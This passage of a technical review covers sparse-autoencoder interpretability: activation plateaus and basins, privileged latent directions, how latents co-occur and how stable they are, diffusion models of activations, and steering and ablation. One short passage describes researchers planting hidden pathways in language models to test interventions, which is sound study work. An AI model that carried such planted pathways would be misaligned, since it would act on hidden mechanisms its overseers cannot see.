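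Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Freezing one type of block at a time tested which was responsible for the plateaus. Freezing meant replacing the block's output at every layer with its average over all the steps between the two prompts, so it could no longer respond to the movement. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely.

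They also found that the MLP blocks are most sensitive to their input near the boundary, which suggests a way for many small effects to add up. Suppose each layer multiplies small gaps between activations by 1.3 near a boundary and by 0.8 elsewhere. After eleven layers, a gap near the boundary would be about 18 times as large, and a gap elsewhere would shrink to about 9% of its original size. In a real model, the numbers would vary by layer, and points would move away from the boundary as the gaps grew.

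Later layers also appear to actively cancel disturbances. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes an experiment that added a vector to a model's residual stream and followed it through the layers. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed activations returned towards 1. Dilution alone could cause this, because each layer adds more to the residual stream and so makes the disturbance a smaller part of the total. But the disturbance also shrank exponentially when measured along its own direction, which dilution can't explain. Since layers only add to the residual stream, some of them must have added a component in the opposite direction.

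#### Do plateaus require superposition?

The theory behind the July 2024 report was that a model computing in superposition has to clean up interference between features, which would explain why its MLP blocks learn to produce plateaus. In the comments on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader named Lawrence objected that a model without superposition would show the same results.

His argument assumes only that the model behaves correctly on normal text and that it reads information off along particular directions. When a multiple-choice question is preceded by five worked examples, using a different set of examples changes the activation slightly but doesn't change the right answer. A model that answers correctly must therefore be insensitive to such variations, which produces a plateau around real activations. Training doesn't force the model to be consistent far from normal text, so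 we shouldn't expect plateaus there.

Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't tell us whether a model uses superposition, but replied that correct behaviour still needs explaining and that the argument leaves open *how* the model manages to be insensitive. He considered it unlikely that the insensitivity appears only when the final activation becomes a prediction, since the difference between real and random directions had vanished when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. He thought it more likely that a disturbance shrinks as it passes through the layers, which would still be error correction of some kind, whether or not superposition is the reason for it. The layer-by-layer experiments of 2025 support this view, but they don't answer Lawrence's objection, because a model could use its MLP blocks to suppress either interference or ordinary variation in text.

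Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list similar alternatives. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or real activations could lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface within activation space, and later layers could move nearby points back onto it. Neither explanation requires the model to correct errors feature by feature.

If plateaus come from the correction of individual features, then a synthetic activation made of a few true features should have one, and a missing plateau is evidence of a problem with the latents or with how the recipe combines them. But if plateaus come from familiarity with normal text, a combination of true features could lack one because no text produces that combination. The experiment on GPT-2 can't distinguish between these explanations.

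### Real and artificial activations in larger models

The comparison between real and random activations has since become sharper, and it no longer looks quite as it did in 2024. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They used three kinds of artificial activation, none of them built from SAE latents:

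- *Norm-matched* activations point in random directions and have realistic lengths.
- *Shuffled* activations take each coordinate from a different real activation, which keeps the spread of every coordinate but destroys the relations between them.
- *Gaussian* activations are the same kind as the random activations in the GPT-2 experiments.

They rotated each activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, then passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured two properties of the output. *Norm growth* is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. *Speed* is how fast the output changes as the input rotates, so a low speed means the output is not very sensitive to the rotation.

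Real activations mostly grow moderately as they pass through a layer. Gaussian and shuffled ones tend to grow less, and at many layers they shrink. This difference is enough to tell them apart. Finlayson and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real activation scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

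| Model | Norm growth, Gaussian, best layer | Norm growth, Gaussian, first layer | Barrier, Gaussian | Barrier, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.851 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The best-layer figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of 13 to 15 layers. At the last layers tested, separation falls to 0.555 in Llama and to chance in Qwen. It is also weaker at the first layer, the nearest equivalent to where the GPT-2 experiments intervened. But it is high across much of the middle of all three models.

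Finlayson and colleagues found that as synthetic activations pass through the layers, their norm growth gradually approaches that of real activations. They interpret this as a sign of error correction, in which the model moves unfamiliar activations towards regions it normally uses.

The speed results are harder to reconcile with the 2024 picture. Real activations lie in *basins*, regions where speed is lower than elsewhere on the circle, as expected if they have plateaus. But Gaussian and shuffled activations lie in basins too, and over a single layer their speed profiles don't differ significantly from those of real activations.

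When the circle passes through two real activations and its points go through several layers, there is usually a *barrier* (a stretch of high speed with a separate basin on either side) between the two activations. Two synthetic activations generally share one basin instead. The last two columns of the table show how well barrier height distinguishes real pairs from synthetic ones, based on 128 pairs of each kind.

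Basins also seem to affect what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues turned activations from English text towards Chinese. Llama continued in English while an activation stayed in its original basin, and switched to Chinese once the activation crossed into the next one. This fits Janiak and colleagues' view that boundaries between regions mark differences in meaning.

The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. In the GPT-2 experiments, the AP step depended on the absolute amount of change after ten or more layers. A basin is low only relative to the rest of the circle, and Finlayson and colleagues measured it over far fewer layers, so a Gaussian activation could be in a basin and still be more sensitive than a real one. The models also differ, as does the context in some experiments, where Finlayson and colleagues removed all the preceding text except a start-of-sequence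 marker.

Even so, the newer results make it risky to say that artificial activations have no plateau. In these larger models, real activations stand out because each tends to have its own basin, surrounded by barriers. The AP step can't detect this, since it follows one activation at a time and stops as soon as the late layers have changed by 20. A synthetic-structured activation in GPT-2 might share a calm region with many other synthetic activations or have a small region to itself.

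## Does the gap show that sparse autoencoders misdescribe the model?

Synthetic activations don't fully match real ones, especially in robustness, and it is tempting to blame the SAE. But "the SAE describes the model correctly" combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- *Privileged directions*: the model itself treats the directions of latents differently from other directions.
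- *Free combination*: latents can appear in any combination, so any set with plausible sparsities and strengths makes a realistic activation.
- *Complete list*: a list of the active latents and their strengths tells us everything that matters about an activation.

The 2024 experiments mainly tested whether latents can be combined freely, and the results are evidence against this. They leave open whether the model has privileged directions. GPT-2 could respond abnormally to random sets of latents even if every latent were a true feature, just as words drawn at random from a correct dictionary do not make a sentence.

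The results are mixed for the complete list of active latents. GPT-2 responds to SAE reconstructions almost as it does to the original activations, so the list keeps most of the information the model uses. But for a person to interpret the list, each latent must also mean the same thing regardless of which others are active.

### Does the model privilege the directions of latents?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested privileged directions in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Suppose the model has one threshold for gender and another for wealth. A push split evenly between the two might then reach neither threshold, even if an equally large push along one of them would have reached it. To check for this, they did the following:

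1. Take two directions and remove any overlap, so that they are perpendicular to each other and to the base activation.
2. Rotate the base towards each direction alone, and record the angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ at which the change in the late layers crosses a threshold.
3. Rotate it towards mixtures of the two. The mixing angle $\varphi$ runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second), and each mixture has its own crossing angle $\alpha(\varphi)$.
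4. Find the exponent $p$ that best fits all these angles in the equation below.

$$\frac{1}{\sin^p\alpha(\varphi)} = \frac{\cos^p\varphi}{\sin^p\alpha_1} + \frac{\sin^p\varphi}{\sin^p\alpha_2}$$

If $p = 2$, the equation describes an ellipse. After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, only the total size of the push matters, so mixtures work as well as single directions. If $p$ is above 2, mixtures need a larger push. Suppose each direction alone crosses the threshold at 30°. An even mixture also crosses at 30° if $p = 2$, but at about 31.5° if $p = 2.28$ and 34° if $p = 3$. As $p$ grows without limit, the angle approaches 45°, because each direction then has an independent threshold.

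If the exponent is $p = 2$, the model's sensitivity has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions. A model in superposition has more features than dimensions, so it couldn't make every feature stand out from mixtures of features.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (from matched pairs of prompts) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
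| MELBO (found by searching for large downstream effects) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of real activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

$p$ is clearly higher for SAE latents than for the three controls, so their directions do seem to be privileged in the model. The effect is small, since an even mixture of two latents needs only about 4% more perturbation than either alone. This may be because latents only roughly match the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions tilted to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

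They also warn that a direction must have $p$ above 2 to be a feature, but that this is not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest possible $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high exponent is therefore not enough to show that a latent is a feature, let alone that its label is right.

They tested only the 33 most active latents of an SAE with about 16,000, in one layer of one model, and these may well be the most reliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine, while the rarest tended to appear in only one. We now have decent evidence that some common latents have a special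 role in the model, but we can't assume the same for rare ones, or for Bloom's SAE on GPT-2.

### Which latents occur together?

Giglemiani and colleagues matched how often each latent fires but not which latents fire together, which they left for future work. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied this in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2, they recorded the active latents on about 2 million tokens and compared how often latents fired together with how often they would if they were independent. For example, two independent latents that each fire on 1% of tokens should fire together about 200 times in 2 million tokens.

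Many pairs of latents fired together much less often than they would if they were independent, and some fired together more often. The pairs that fired together more often formed clusters, some with a clear internal structure. One cluster in GPT-2's layer 0 has eight latents. Seven each respond to one day of the week, and the eighth fires alongside them when the token has no space in front of it ("Monday" rather than " Monday"). Viewed alone, the eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday, and its role becomes clear only from the latents it fires with.

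How strongly each latent fires can matter too. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2b that fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". When both are active, the phrase tends to be "many of" if the first is stronger and "almost all of" if the second is.

None of the 2024 recipes preserves such rules. A synthetic activation could contain the latents for both Tuesday and Friday, or the "no space" latent without a latent for any day. If it contained two latents from the "of" cluster, the ratio between their inherited strengths would be accidental.

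Standard SAE training doesn't teach these rules either, because the sparsity penalty doesn't depend on which latents appear together. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that this is equivalent to assuming that the latents' strengths are independent. An SAE could therefore have the right directions and still generate activations poorly.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes an ambiguity in co-occurrence. Two latents may fire together because they jointly represent one concept, or because they represent separate concepts that often come up in the same text. We have to read the latents as a unit only in the first case.

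Clarke and colleagues also found that most latents remain interpretable on their own, and that clusters become smaller and less common as SAEs get wider. They still found clusters in a GPT-2 SAE with about as many latents as the one in the synthetic-activation experiments. But they only observed which latents fire on text and didn't decode new combinations, so we don't know whether synthetic activations built to match co-occurrence would have plateaus.

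### How stable is the list of latents?

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether adding "yellow" to "shovel" adds latents without removing those for "shovel". This should happen if latents stand for properties, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

They put a noun into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the latents active on the noun. They then added up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours and sizes, and recorded the noun's latents again. If $S_0$ is the original set of latents and $S_k$ is the set after $k$ adjectives, the *lost-latent rate* is

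$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

For example, if the noun starts with 40 active latents and 16 of them vanish, the rate is 40%. Across 200 nouns with their adjectives, the rate was usually between 20% and 60%. It rose by about 20 percentage points from one adjective to five, and the first adjective caused the largest loss. The rate also tended to rise with depth, and for a single adjective it levelled off at about 50% in the later layers.

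The figures for GPT-2 small are hard to interpret because its SAEs in this study allow only a fixed number of active latents, so any new latent must replace an old one. Bolik and colleagues note this limitation, but they saw similar losses in Gemma 3 models, whose SAEs don't fix this number.

To check whether SAEs always lose latents this way, researchers trained SAEs on artificial activations made from independent features. When they combined two features, SAEs that were wide enough kept nearly all the expected latents. Using an SAE therefore doesn't inevitably cause the losses seen on real text.

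Interference between latents might explain part of the loss. When Bolik and colleagues added randomly chosen latent directions to Gemma activations, they saw similar losses in some layers, mainly the early and middle ones. But the losses from adjectives usually grew with depth. The loss might also occur because a specific latent, such as one for yellow tools, activates in place of a general one. However, the losses were similar in SAEs trained with a method designed to reduce this.

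These measurements all describe the SAE's code, not how the model responds. GPT-2's attention blocks bring information about "yellow" to the position of "shovel", which changes the activation there, and the SAE may be representing that change correctly. Bolik and colleagues didn't test whether restoring the lost latents would change the model's output.

The lost-latent rate also doesn't account for strength, so a latent that drops from 0.1 to 0 counts as much as one that drops from 30 to 0. In GPT-2 activations, the two strongest of about 21 active latents make up 59% of the total strength, which leaves an average of about 2% for each of the others. Losing eight of these weak latents would give a rate of 38% but remove only about 17% of the total strength.

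The study shows that the list of latents is a poor guide to which properties the model represents, because the model may still represent a shovel when the "shovel" latent is missing. But it doesn't show that the list leaves out information the model needs.

### Learning what activations look like without a dictionary

If an SAE has no rules for which combinations occur, one alternative is to learn the distribution of activations directly. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it on a billion residual-stream activations from Llama models. In training, they mixed each activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

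$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learned to undo the mixing. To create a new activation, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. This uses no latents and doesn't assume that concepts are directions.

The Fréchet distance measures how much two sets of points differ in their means and covariances. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for activations generated by the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for SAE reconstructions. Two samples of real activations scored 0.22, which is effectively the minimum. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the diffusion model scored 5.93 and the SAE 6.91, with a minimum of 2.60. The SAE's task was easier because it started from real activations, but it was also a much smaller network. For the smaller Llama, the SAE had 0.1 billion parameters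 and the diffusion model had 3.3 billion.

We can't tell from the Fréchet distance whether the generated activations would pass the tests in this field. The random activations in the GPT-2 experiments match the mean and covariance of real ones, so they would score close to the minimum, yet GPT-2 responds to them differently. Luo and colleagues didn't test their generated activations for plateaus.

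One test did involve the language model's own response. The researchers mixed real activations from the larger Llama with equal parts noise, had the diffusion model clean them up, and put them back into Llama. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. However, the diffusion model started from a noisy version of the real activation, so the test shows that it is good at repairing activations but doesn't show whether it can create realistic ones from nothing.

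### What this means for steering and ablation

Researchers often test what a latent does by changing its strength. *Steering* adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, and *ablation* removes the latent's contribution:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,d_j, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_j d_j$$

Synthetic activations and steering can both create combinations of latents that text would never produce. Sometimes this is deliberate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal response to each prompt, so that the steering latents would be off-topic.

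The 2024 results don't transfer directly to steering and ablation, which usually change one latent, because the recipes replaced every latent. A small edit may stay within the plateau around the real activation and have little effect. But Luo and colleagues observe that the vector added in steering often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. In GPT-2, a push towards another real activation caused a blowup, on average, at little more than a third of the activation's length.

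However, edits that move an activation equally far can have different effects. Doubling a latent's strength and ablating it move the activation the same distance in opposite directions, but Giglemiani and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that ablation hurts the model's performance much more. Removing something the model was using may matter more than exaggerating it, or the combination of latents left after ablation may be less natural.

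Luo and colleagues provide better evidence that unnatural combinations interfere with steering. They steered the larger Llama with 500 randomly chosen SAE latents, then used their diffusion model to move each steered activation back towards the normal distribution. Another language model judged how well the resulting text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. At the same fluency, the text expressed the concept more strongly with this correction than without it. This suggests that some latents steer badly because adding them produces an unnatural activation, even when their direction is useful.

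The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a steering benchmark in which SAE latents scored 0.165, below a simple difference between average activations (0.239) and a trained edit (0.543). These scores measure how well the whole intervention works, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the latent's direction. The review also covers attempts to erase concepts by giving SAE latents negative strengths. At a typical setting, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE.

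An experiment can still be valid when it uses unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including SAE reconstruction, move activations away from the model's normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. But if the intervention activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the experiment can give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

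Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases. They first planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 small, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. An intervention's distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor guide to whether its success depended on a planted pathway. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than chance.

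In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the interventions didn't use SAE latents, and about 30% of the successes in one test on Qwen2.5-7B did rely on such neurons. The check was also much less dependable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. We would expect unusual combinations like these if latents don't combine freely.

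If ablating a latent changes the model's answer, the answer depended on that part of the activation. But this doesn't tell us what would happen if the text had left the latent inactive. It would help to compare the result with real passages where the latent is inactive, and to edit related latents together. To turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" in GPT-2, for example, we would replace the Monday latent with the Tuesday latent and leave the "no space" latent on, because removing the Monday latent alone leaves a day-of-the-week token with no specific day.
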